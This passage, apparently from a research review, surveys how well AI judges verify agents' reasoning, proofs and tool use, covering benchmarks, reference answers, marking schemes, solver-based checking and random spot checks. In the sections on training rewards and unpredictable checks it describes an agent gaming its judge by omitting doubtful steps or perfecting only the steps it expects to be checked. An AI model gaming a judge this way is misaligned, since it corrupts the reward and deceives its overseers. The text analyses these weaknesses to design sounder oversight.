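The scores for whole solutions slightly overstate how well judges find errors, because a judge gets full credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if the step it objects to is correct. The scores for finding the first wrong step are stricter, since solutions average about nine steps and a judge gets no credit for picking a nearby step.

The weaker judges failed by approving almost everything. Pandit and colleagues also published the ordinary averages, and the underlying rates can be calculated from the two kinds of average together. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both accepted roughly 98% of the right steps, but Claude caught about 44% of the wrong ones and GPT-4.1 about 14%. Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 58 on ProcessBench, named the first error in only about 1% of flawed solutions.

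Pandit and colleagues also looked at how the three agents judged their own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own work than in the other two agents' work, which looks like own-error dependence. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to detect. Unlike Jin and colleagues' medical-image study, this comparison doesn't adjust for that possibility.

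The paper's one hopeful result is that, on almost every problem, each model judged more of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that judging is easier than solving. But if 58% of the steps are right, a judge that calls every step right will agree with the experts 58% of the time. Beating the share of right steps therefore shows only that the judge does better than it would by approving every step.

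### Noticing an error without finding it

Mittal and Arike planted the errors themselves, so they knew exactly where each one was. They started with 450 solutions, typically about 13 steps long, in which human annotators had approved every step. In each solution, they had a model rewrite one step from the middle so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps, and they left the other steps unchanged. This edit usually leaves the final answer intact, as it did in the remainder example.

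The three judges were models from 2025. In one test they saw the chain only up to a given step and had to say whether that step followed. In the other they saw the whole chain and had to name the bad step or report that there was none. The researchers ran both tests again on the original, sound chains to count false alarms.

| Judge | Wrong single steps caught | Right single steps flagged | Flawed chains flagged | Bad step named exactly | Sound chains flagged |
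|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

If a judge flags 89% of flawed chains but also 55% of sound ones, much of its apparent detection comes from a tendency to object whether or not there is an error. Under ProcessBench's formula, these results would give o4-mini a score of about 64, DeepSeek-V3.1 about 53 and GPT-4.1 about 51. When the judges did flag a flawed chain, they pointed to a step within two of the planted error 76 to 81% of the time, which is useful to a person who can check the nearby steps. They tended to point too early.

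GPT-4.1 was lenient in one study and strict in another, though the tests were nearly the same. On the Hard2Verify problems, it accepted about 93% of the sound solutions and identified the first error in about 12% of the flawed ones. On Mittal and Arike's chains, it accepted only 45% of the sound ones but identified the bad step in 58% of the flawed ones. A judge's leniency is therefore not a fixed trait of the model. It is hard to say what caused the reversal, because the studies used different prompts and problems of very different difficulty. Mittal and Arike's planted errors may also be easier to find, because the line after a planted error continues from the original step and visibly conflicts with the altered one, whereas an agent that makes a real mistake usually builds on it.

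To test whether judges notice missing steps, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference rating of 2.2. The reference came from GPT-4.1, which was given the deleted steps, but it is still a model's opinion, so the exact amount of overrating is uncertain. The judges gave lower ratings as more steps were deleted, but they were poor at ranking one chain against another. Their best correlation with the reference was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement.

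### Grading proofs in 2026

A newer study, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), tested AI judges on three collections of model-written proofs of olympiad-level problems, all graded by human experts. The judges saw each problem and proof and decided whether the whole proof was correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected. In April 2026, balanced accuracy averaged over three prompts ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

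The top balanced accuracy may be closer to the human level than it looks. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites about 90% agreement among graders in competitions that mark answers only as right or wrong. Agreement and balanced accuracy are different measures, but if experts disagree about one case in ten, no judge can match all of their labels.

The smaller models fell behind mostly because they accepted more bad proofs. Their false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than that of the frontier models, while their false rejection rate was only 1.1 points higher. (Naik and colleagues call an accepted bad proof a false negative, which is the reverse of the usual convention.) When judging the same proof three times, the smaller models also gave three matching verdicts less often than the frontier models, by up to about 25%.

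Naik and colleagues read some of the judge's explanations for its false acceptances and found two common patterns. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty argument and endorsed it. Other times it worked out a missing justification itself and passed the proof as if the agent had supplied it, a mistake that a human marker who knows the subject well can also make.

Assigning partial credit is even harder. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error to lose a particular number of points under the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models the researchers evaluated in 2026 did as well as the experts on the two main measures of agreement, although some tests gave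 the judge a reference solution and the marking scheme.

The most demanding material comes from research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces a benchmark of AI-written proofs for problems that mathematicians met in their own work, with reports from expert referees. The judge is allowed to search the web to check whether a proof uses published results correctly, so the researchers blocked the sites where it might find the referees' reports and audited the sites it visited. They also added a preliminary check that the proof addresses the assigned problem, because a proof can be sound in every line but establish a different result.

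GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 2025 judges are no longer the strongest models available, so the best current judges would probably score higher on the same proofs. But today's agents are also stronger, which makes their errors harder for a judge to find.

### Why better agents are harder to judge

Luo and colleagues' stronger command-line agents detected a smaller share of their own errors, but the judge changed along with the agent in that study. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied them separately by having each of 15 models, most of them small or medium-sized open ones, judge solutions from all 15. The solutions covered about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct, so the experiment does not test whether judges can find bad steps behind correct answers.

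Judges can miss more errors when the agent is stronger, because the errors are subtler. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. When Zhou and colleagues had another model search the agents' solutions for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, it found fewer in the work of stronger agents. A strong agent that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution contradicts the mistake. Hard2Verify shows a similar pattern with better models. All three judges it compared found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest agent, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right.

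A stronger judge helps, but less than one might expect. On problems of medium difficulty, the judges' accuracy rose almost linearly with their ability to solve the problems themselves, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%. Zhou and colleagues also found that the gap between GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter judge narrowed when the agent was strong. This was because both judges missed most of the errors, not because the small judge had improved.

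The clearest effect of difficulty was that judges accepted correct answers less often as the problems got harder. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected a correct one. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false rejections contained this kind of mistake.

Giving the judge more time to reason seems to help. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, they found that taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts made hardly any difference. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit from reasoning when the judge picks the better of two responses. On reasoning questions, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters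 went from 77% to 96% accuracy when it reasoned before choosing, using about two and a half times the computation. That task is easier than finding the flaw in a single response, so the gain may not be as large there.

### Missing steps, and how to ask about them

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people catch three types of error in a model's reasoning. The model reasoned about whether the conduct shown in 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text, was acceptable. The researchers then removed a critical step from some chains, added a contradiction to others, and added an invented detail to others. Each of 800 people read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They caught 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details but only 39% of the missing steps. They reported errors in 15.5% of the unaltered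 chains.

Six models did the same task, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the paper's 2026 revision. They caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. Both people and models probably miss omissions because there are no two conflicting lines to compare, as there are in a contradiction. It is also less clear what counts as an omission, since every writer leaves out steps that seem obvious and readers can reasonably disagree about which ones the argument needed.

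The Hard2Verify proofs include naturally occurring examples of arguments with something missing. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an identity held in general but had proved it only at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted both steps. Every line in such a proof might look fine, so the judge has to work out what is missing.

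Judges are much better at finding omissions when the prompt tells them what to look for. Park and colleagues tried three prompts. The last column of the table gives J, Gupta and Joshi's combination of the two error rates, calculated here by counting the omissions as the wrong candidates.

| Instruction to the judge | Omissions caught | Sound chains flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.11 |
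| Say which of three defined types of error is present, if any | 79% | 20% | 0.59 |
| Also check whether a necessary premise is missing | 90% | 50% | 0.40 |

Defining the types of error more than doubled the detection of omissions without adding false alarms. Pressing the judge further caught a few more omissions, but the judge then objected to half of the sound chains and became worse at recognising the other two types of error. The first row shows roughly what happens when a designer only asks whether the reasoning is correct. To get the results in the second row, the designer has to have thought of omissions beforehand.

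Prompt wording also matters for proofs. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step evaluation, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy was about 27% lower than with their other prompts, because the model began to reject correct proofs. They suggest that a judge working line by line may miss how the overall structure resolves an apparent local problem. But Pandit and colleagues got better results from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they asked for a verdict on every step and identified the first error from those verdicts, instead of asking for the first error directly. Gemini's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while the same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6. Designers therefore have to test the wording with the particular judge they use.

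No single prompt caught every error, so Naik and colleagues combined 12, which they found through an automated search for gpt-oss-120B. Each prompt takes a different approach to checking. One tells the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial, which takes advantage of the judge's tendency to fill gaps silently. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led the model to the real error. The best single prompt did so for 108. GPT-5 Mini had identified the real errors using the correct proof and marking rubric, and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations.

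Rejecting a proof whenever any prompt finds fault would not work, because some of these prompts rejected as many as 37% of correct proofs. The researchers therefore built a second set of 12 calls, with one general prompt run five times and seven specialised prompts run once each, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one collection from 75.5% to 85.2%. Most of these votes came from different prompts, whereas in Hard2Verify and the medical-image study, where repeated votes had done little for the judges, every vote came from the same prompt. Rejecting on a single objection is also a problem when combining models. Mittal and Arike estimate that their three judges together could catch more than 98% of the wrong steps, but this rule would also reject at least 30% of the correct ones, since DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flags that many.

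### How reliable is reliable enough?

Suppose a judge filters an agent's proofs, half of which are correct, and accepts 90% of the correct ones. If at most one in ten accepted proofs may be wrong, the judge can accept no more than 10% of the wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was near that level in April 2026, if its error rates on correct and wrong proofs were about equal. If at most one in a hundred accepted proofs may be wrong, the limit is 0.9%, and none of the judges described here comes close. That limit falls to 0.1% if only one in ten of the agent's proofs is correct.

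A judge that scores well on single steps may still be a poor filter for whole chains. o4-mini wrongly flagged 10.4% of correct steps. At that rate, a judge that checked each step separately would accept only about a quarter of correct 13-step chains, assuming its mistakes were independent. When o4-mini read whole chains at once, it accepted about 60% of the correct ones. The designer therefore needs error rates for whole candidates, measured on work by the agent that will use the filter. A filter for proofs doesn't need to find the exact step that went wrong. It also doesn't need to tell whether the written steps show how the agent found the result, because that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

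A training reward needs more than a low average error rate, because averaging over many calls doesn't correct a type of mistake that the judge accepts every time. Park and colleagues gave a judge 50 chains with each type of error, five times each. It caught the contradictions on every call but missed 29 of the 50 omissions all five times. An agent trained with such a judge could raise its reward by leaving out a doubtful step instead of getting it right. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, so the designer has to measure false acceptance separately for each type of error. These measurements also go out of date during training, because a better agent makes fewer of the surface errors that judges catch most easily.

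If the reward goes to individual steps, the judge must also locate the error. All three of Mittal and Arike's judges tended to place it too early. A judge that marks line 3 as wrong when the mistake is in line 4 penalises the agent for a correct step.

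## What does a judge gain from knowing something the agent does not?

There are three main arguments for giving the judge more than the problem and the agent's text. First, a judge with a reference answer can compare two answers instead of solving the problem, so a weaker model may be able to judge a stronger one. Second, a judge with access to the world, for example through a database query or a running program, can get evidence that the agent's text cannot supply. Third, if the agent cannot predict which parts of its work the judge will check, it cannot save its effort for those parts.

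Only the argument about unpredictable checks depends entirely on the agent's ignorance. A database query is just as informative if the agent could have run it too. The value of a reference answer depends partly on the agent not having seen it. If the agent has seen it, the judge can still compare the output with it, but the agent can copy the answer, so a match no longer shows that it can do the task.

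### Comparing instead of solving

Suppose a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. What expense should it report for 2023 under the accounting standard IFRS 16? To judge an answer without a reference, a model has to know that the standard lets companies spread the cost of leasing low-value items evenly over the lease. It then has to halve the $21,000 total to get $10,500 a year and take nine twelfths of that, which is $7,875. A judge with a reference answer mainly has to check whether the candidate answer is also $7,875.

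The question comes from *No Free Labels* by Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025). They had financial professionals write 160 such questions with full solutions, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark after correcting its reference answers. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of the models judged the same answers. The researchers measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table covers only the questions GPT-4o answered correctly, so that its answers could also serve as references.

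| Reference given to the judge | All these questions | Questions the judge could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed by experts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Expert's answer | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

As expected, the reference helped most on problems the judge could not solve itself. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with expert references than GPT-4o could without them. But even with the expert's solution, the judges still did worse on questions they could not answer. Comparing an answer with a reference takes some understanding, because the judge has to decide whether an answer that uses different wording or a different method is equivalent.

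The reference has to contain knowledge the judge lacks. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references on questions it had got wrong, its κ for picking the right answer from a pair was only 0.16. The experts also had the reference solutions when they marked the answers, so some of the gain in agreement may come from the judge and the expert consulting the same document.

### Letting the grader cheat

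In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for privileged information. They borrow the term from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who used it for extra material that helps a learner. They describe five kinds that might help a judge. A worked solution suits questions with one right answer. A rating guideline lists what to look for in answers to a particular request, such as whether an omelette recipe mentions a splash of cold water. Earlier human ratings can show the judge how people scored similar answers. Saved search results supply facts that change over time, and a caption or transcript can help a judge that handles images or sound badly.

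Their first test used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 requests with two responses each, where the judge must pick the response that people preferred. The judges received guidelines here, without reference answers. These are the percentages they got right:

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with guidelines | 94.4 | 96.6 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 96.8 |
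| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.1 | 92.2 | 63.5 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with guidelines | 88.0 | 95.0 | 77.2 | 90.2 | 89.6 |

The guidelines roughly halved the larger model's errors. They also moved it from 35th to 3rd on the benchmark's public ranking, among models trained specially for this kind of task. The smaller model with guidelines performed almost exactly as well as the larger one without them. Both models improved most on Chat Hard, which contains requests designed to mislead a judge.

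For the Chat and Safety sets, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 20 rated responses from each subset, had it distil guidelines from them, and applied these to every request in that subset. For Chat Hard and Reasoning, they wrote a guideline by hand, because a model would not guess what counts as a good response in these sets. The judge's instructions were therefore fitted to the test and partly derived from the test's answers. A company could reasonably collect 20 rated examples of its own, but 94.4% probably overstates what a judge would achieve with guidelines written before anyone had seen ratings.

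The second benchmark, Vibe-Eval, has 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by a human expert. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answered them, and people rated each pair of answers. Giving the judges a reference answer, a guideline and a caption more than doubled their correlation with the average of five human ratings, raising it by over 0.35. Both Gemini judges then came closer to that average than individual human raters did. On the hard questions, the correlation for Gemini 1.5 Pro tripled. Reference answers helped most, adding over 0.20, while captions added at most 0.07 without a reference answer and very little with one. Human raters also improved with this information, but by less.

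The paper gives two accounts of how the Vibe-Eval guidelines were made. In one, a model derived them from the human ratings for each question. In the other, someone wrote them to stress correctness over length. If a model did use the ratings, the guidelines gave the judge information about the ratings it was meant to predict. The reference answers don't have this problem, since the benchmark already included them.

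The evidence from mathematics is cleaner. Human experts compared 136 pairs of solutions to olympiad-level problems from the MathOdyssey set, and several models judged the same pairs with and without the correct solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and seeing the correct solution raised its correlation with the experts from 0.34 to 0.71. The lighter judges, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did better with the solution than any judge did without it. This is good evidence that a weaker judge can assess stronger agents. However, a simple program that only checked final answers against the correct one had a correlation of 0.60, and just three of the model judges beat it. When a problem has a single answer, most of the benefit may be available without a model judge.

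Privileged information did not make judges less partial to their own answers. For each bias, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues calculated the share of a judge's errors on Vibe-Eval that the bias would explain. With the information, the share fell from 73.3% to 63.6% for preferring long answers and from 20.0% to 9.1% for preferring neat formatting, but rose from 43.3% to 45.5% for preferring the judge's own answers. Total errors fell, so the number of self-favouring errors may still have fallen too. The percentages would fit 13 of 30 errors without the information and 5 of 11 with it. If the counts are that small, they show little about any of the biases.

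In the same paper, the researchers gave some of the privileged information to the agent instead. They chose mathematics problems that two Gemini models solved less than 10% of the time and turned each correct solution into three hints that did not reveal the answer. With all three hints, the models' accuracy rose from almost zero to about 80%. A designer who shares the judge's material with the agent is therefore testing a much easier skill.

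### Solutions and marking schemes

All the judges in *Graders should cheat* were models from 2024, and a stronger model needs less help. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested newer judges on harder material in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Three models wrote proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Six judges then scored the proofs with different documents, including a reference solution and a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from reference solutions. For one problem, the scheme gives two points for showing that two polynomials must lack the same term and nothing for only stating theorems. The table shows the average difference between the judges' scores and the experts' scores, in points.

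| Judge | Neither document | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Every judge improved when given either the marking scheme or the solution, but the scheme helped much more. Giving judges the solution as well as the scheme helped only o3. With the scheme, DeepSeek-R1 scored proofs more accurately than o3 and GPT-5 did without it, but GPT-4o with the scheme did not, which limits the argument about weak judges.

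Without the documents, o3 tended to give scores closer to the middle of the scale. It gave the worst proofs 1.7 points too many on average, and gave good proofs 0.8 points fewer than it did with the documents. Ma and colleagues conclude that a judge without the documents cannot tell how far a proof has progressed towards a solution.

Part of the gain from the scheme has little to do with mathematics, though. The experts had used the same scheme, and o3's accuracy dropped when the researchers gave it a newly generated one instead. A scheme sets how many points to deduct for a missing lemma, a convention that no judge could derive from the proof. Knowing that convention matters more for reproducing a particular examiner's scores than for finding out whether a proof is right.

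These judges still somewhat favored their own work. On average, with both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many but scored o3's proofs almost exactly right. DeepSeek-R1 overscored Gemini's proofs nearly as much as its own, so Gemini's errors were probably hard for other judges to notice too.

More recent studies differ on which document matters. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), two Gemini models marked computer-science exams. Removing the reference solution raised the smaller model's average error from 3.34 to 4.13 points and changed its marking from too harsh to far too generous. The error of the newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 1.23 to 1.63 points on 100 students, but the margins of error overlapped. Removing the breakdown of points made almost no difference to either model. The other guidelines in the prompt may have made the breakdown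 redundant, or exam answers may leave less room for argument about partial credit than olympiad proofs do.

On one set in the olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues, the rubric helped the judges rank solutions but did not bring their scores closer to the human ones. Removing it lowered the average correlation between model and human grades from 0.50 to 0.39, but the average error stayed at about two points. Some small judges did worse with the rubric. It also affected the judges' agreement with each other more than their agreement with people, so agreement among judges who share a rubric is weaker evidence than it looks.

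### Evidence from outside the agent's text

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and an agent replies that it has issued one. The reply reads the same whether or not any money moved, so no judge, however capable, can tell from the reply alone. The judge can find out with a simple query of the payments table. This gain differs from that of a reference answer, which makes up for a lack of ability that may disappear as models improve. A better model might solve the accounting problem without the reference, but it would still need the query to learn whether the refund was issued, because that fact is not in the text.

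The judge in Anthropic's application builder had this kind of access, but at first it tested too little. A judge with access can also draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence, as the medical-image judges often did.

In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this last weakness by having a program do the reasoning. In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March.

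1. A model breaks the request into small questions of fact, such as the total cost and the arrival date.
2. Ordinary code reads the answers from the tool results in the execution trace where it can, and the model extracts the rest.
3. The model writes the user's conditions as formal rules in Dafny, a language for programs that a machine can prove correct.
4. A solver called Z3 checks the rules. The cost of $750 passes, but the hotel date fails, so the judge rejects the trip.

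The researchers compared this with other ways of using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. These are average accuracies, in percent, over the work of seven agents:

| What the judge does | Safe use of tools | Everyday tasks with many conditions | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the trace | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Reads the trace as organised data | 65.3 | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| Writes and runs Python checks | 66.4 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
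| Uses the solver | 76.2 | 74.8 | 93.7 |

In a separate test on invented results, ordinary judges were less accurate on larger agents, scoring 78 to 85% on an agent with 7 billion parameters and 62 to 71% on one with 72 billion. With the solver, even the smallest judge stayed above 90%. One reason may be that the solver used only the agent's actions and tool outputs, not its explanations.

These numbers need some caution because three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, voted on which traces were acceptable, with no person or test to check them. The figures therefore measure agreement with a panel of models that read the same traces. Oddly, when Claude simply read the trace, it agreed with the panel only about 60% of the time, even though it was a member. The study is good evidence that a judge gains from calculating instead of estimating, but it does not measure what a judge gains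 by inspecting the final state, because none of the judges looked at a real booking system.

### Checks the agent cannot predict

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, two of them faulty, and the judge has time to check five. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 ways to choose five steps, and C(18,5) = 8,568 of them avoid both faults. If the judge chooses at random and recognises any fault it checks, it finds at least one with probability

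1 − C(18,5) / C(20,5) = 1 − 8,568 / 15,504 ≈ 45%.

Checking 10 steps would raise the chance of detection to 76%, and checking 15 would raise it to 95%. But an agent that knows which five steps the judge will check can make sure those five are right and avoid detection.

How much a judge gains by keeping its checks unpredictable depends on how the faults arise. If they are accidents that could fall at any step, a judge that always checks the first five steps also finds one 45% of the time, so choosing at random adds nothing. Random choice helps when the agent puts its effort into the steps that get checked, either because it knows which they are or because training has rewarded work that passes. The benefit grows over many jobs. An agent that leaves two faults in each of five solutions has about a 5% chance of getting all five past a judge that picks new steps at random each time, but a 100%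 chance if the judge always checks the same five steps and the agent has learned which ones.

The calculation also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about a step. A judge with GPT-4.1's error rates on Mittal and Arike's single steps might check five random steps and reject the solution if it objects to any of them. It would then reject about two thirds of the solutions with two faults and, if its mistakes were independent, about 45% of the solutions with none. Random checks work much better when each check, such as a comparison with a record, has a definite result.

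*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out how much a series of such checks can establish. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The verifier should usually accept true claims and rarely accept false ones, whatever the prover replies. In the paper, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, but the reasoning would also apply to an AI judge that met the same conditions.

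Their example is a conference schedule that a model reports as free of conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser keeps a private record of the draws, the results and the evidence so far. The organiser reveals each requirement only when asking about it, after the model can no longer change the schedule.

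If at least one of J requirements fails, checking one at random finds a failure with probability at least 1/J. A false claim therefore passes each check with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q. The organiser rejects the schedule after any failed check and accepts it when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds however the model adapts its replies.

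Random checking can take surprisingly many passes. With 20 requirements and δ = 5%, the evidence grows by a factor of 1/0.95 per pass and has to reach 20, which takes 59 passes. Checking the whole list once would take only 20 checks and leave no doubt. Random checks save work when a false claim fails a large share of them, as in the classic case of checking a matrix product. The verifier multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector of zeros and ones, which is much quicker than multiplying the two large matrices again. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so five passes are enough for the same 5% limit.

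A long series of checks also gives a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly 99% of the time and the model always replies adequately. The schedule must pass 60 checks, so a sound one is guaranteed only about a 55% chance of being accepted. With five matrix tests, that chance rises to about 95%.

The judge can still ask targeted questions and keep this guarantee. Zhang and colleagues let the organiser follow up on anything suspicious, as long as each round that counts as evidence has a fixed chance of being a random check. If that chance is one half, each pass counts for about half as much. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence.

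Replacing the human verifier with a model that judges by reading is harder, because the proof needs a limit on how often a check passes a false claim that holds for anything the prover might write. An average error rate from a benchmark doesn't guarantee this. When the researchers simulated the procedure with a second language model as the verifier, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

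Random draws have one practical advantage over a secret reference answer, which is that they need to stay hidden from the agent only until it submits its work. The judge can then explain exactly what it checked and make a new draw next time, whereas a reference answer loses much of its value for future attempts once the agent has seen it.

### What the information costs, and tasks without a reference

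Each question and solution in the finance benchmark took about an hour to write, clean and verify, or roughly 160 hours for the set. GPT-4o's confirmed answers were nearly as useful to the judges as the experts' own, so an expert might save time by correcting a model's solution instead of writing one. Ma and colleagues had a model write the marking schemes, and their experts considered about 85% of them reasonable.

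The judge's reference material has to be prepared only once per problem, however many candidates there are. *RefGrader* (2025) describes a judge for competition proofs that sorts the known solutions to a problem into groups and compares each candidate with the most similar group. The sorting and rubric design happen once, and the judge can reuse the results for every later attempt. This suits training and testing, where agents may attempt the same problem thousands of times. It suits everyday use less well, because a task often comes up only once and someone who had already written the correct answer would not need the agent.

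Many tasks have no reference answer. A legal argument or a plan for reorganising a team can be good in many ways, and nobody yet knows the answer to a new research question. A model can write the missing reference, but this tends to add little. *No Free Labels* shows this for the questions that the judge gets wrong. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), which trained small models to score short answers in school tests, removing a model-written sample solution changed the accuracy score by only 0.1 points on average. Those models had learned from human scores, so they may have needed a sample less than an untrained judge would.

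A designer without a reference can still use the other two advantages. The judge of a research brief can open the cited filings to check whether the figures appear there, and it can pick at random which citations to check. Neither requires knowing what the ideal brief would say. But these checks cover only the parts of the work that have a definite answer, not whether the brief asks the right questions or reaches a sensible conclusion.

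For those parts, people usually write criteria and have a model apply them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against trusting such verdicts, but ran into the same difficulty, because only 15 of the 54 groups of tasks in its benchmark had human labels. The researchers tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then used it to label the other 39 groups. They acknowledge that this treats the model's labels as the correct answers, and explain that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

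## What happens when the judge's extra information is wrong?

Suppose the expert who wrote the reference answer to the telephone-lease question had forgotten that the lease began in April, and put the 2023 expense at $10,500, a full year's cost. A judge that follows this reference will reject the correct answer, $7,875, and accept any candidate that makes the expert's mistake. Using a reference therefore means trusting the person who wrote it instead of the judge. The same applies to hidden tests, marking schemes and notes from earlier reviewers.

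### An agent that is better than the answer key

Suppose an agent answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and 10% of the reference answers are wrong, with the faulty references spread evenly over the questions it gets right and wrong. On average, the judge rejects 9.5 of the 95 right answers because they differ from a faulty reference. If none of the five wrong answers matches a faulty reference, the judge rejects those too. About two thirds of the 14.5 rejections are then mistakes. The table repeats the calculation for other agents.

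| Questions the agent gets right | Measured score | Candidates rejected | Right answers among them | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 55 | 5 | 9% |
| 80 | 72 | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| 95 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 66% |
| 99 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 91% |

Every agent's score is 90% of what it should be, so the ranking is still correct and nothing looks wrong. But anyone who studies the best agent's failures to learn what it cannot do will mostly be studying errors in the references. The scores also understate progress. The last agent makes a fifth as many errors as the one above it, but the judge rejects only a quarter fewer of its answers.

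Errors in the references are unlikely to be independent of the agent's errors. Question writers probably make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where the agent is also more likely to fail, so the judge would reject fewer right answers because of faulty references than the table suggests. The agent may also make the same mistake as the reference, and the judge would then pass a wrong answer. The risk is greater when a model similar to the agent wrote the references.

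### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task gives the agent a reported problem in an open-source Python project. Hidden tests check whether the agent's change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 possible tasks to select the 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so this percentage doesn't apply to the full set of 500. The 82 faulty tasks found are about 16% of that set, and there may be more among the tasks outside the audit.

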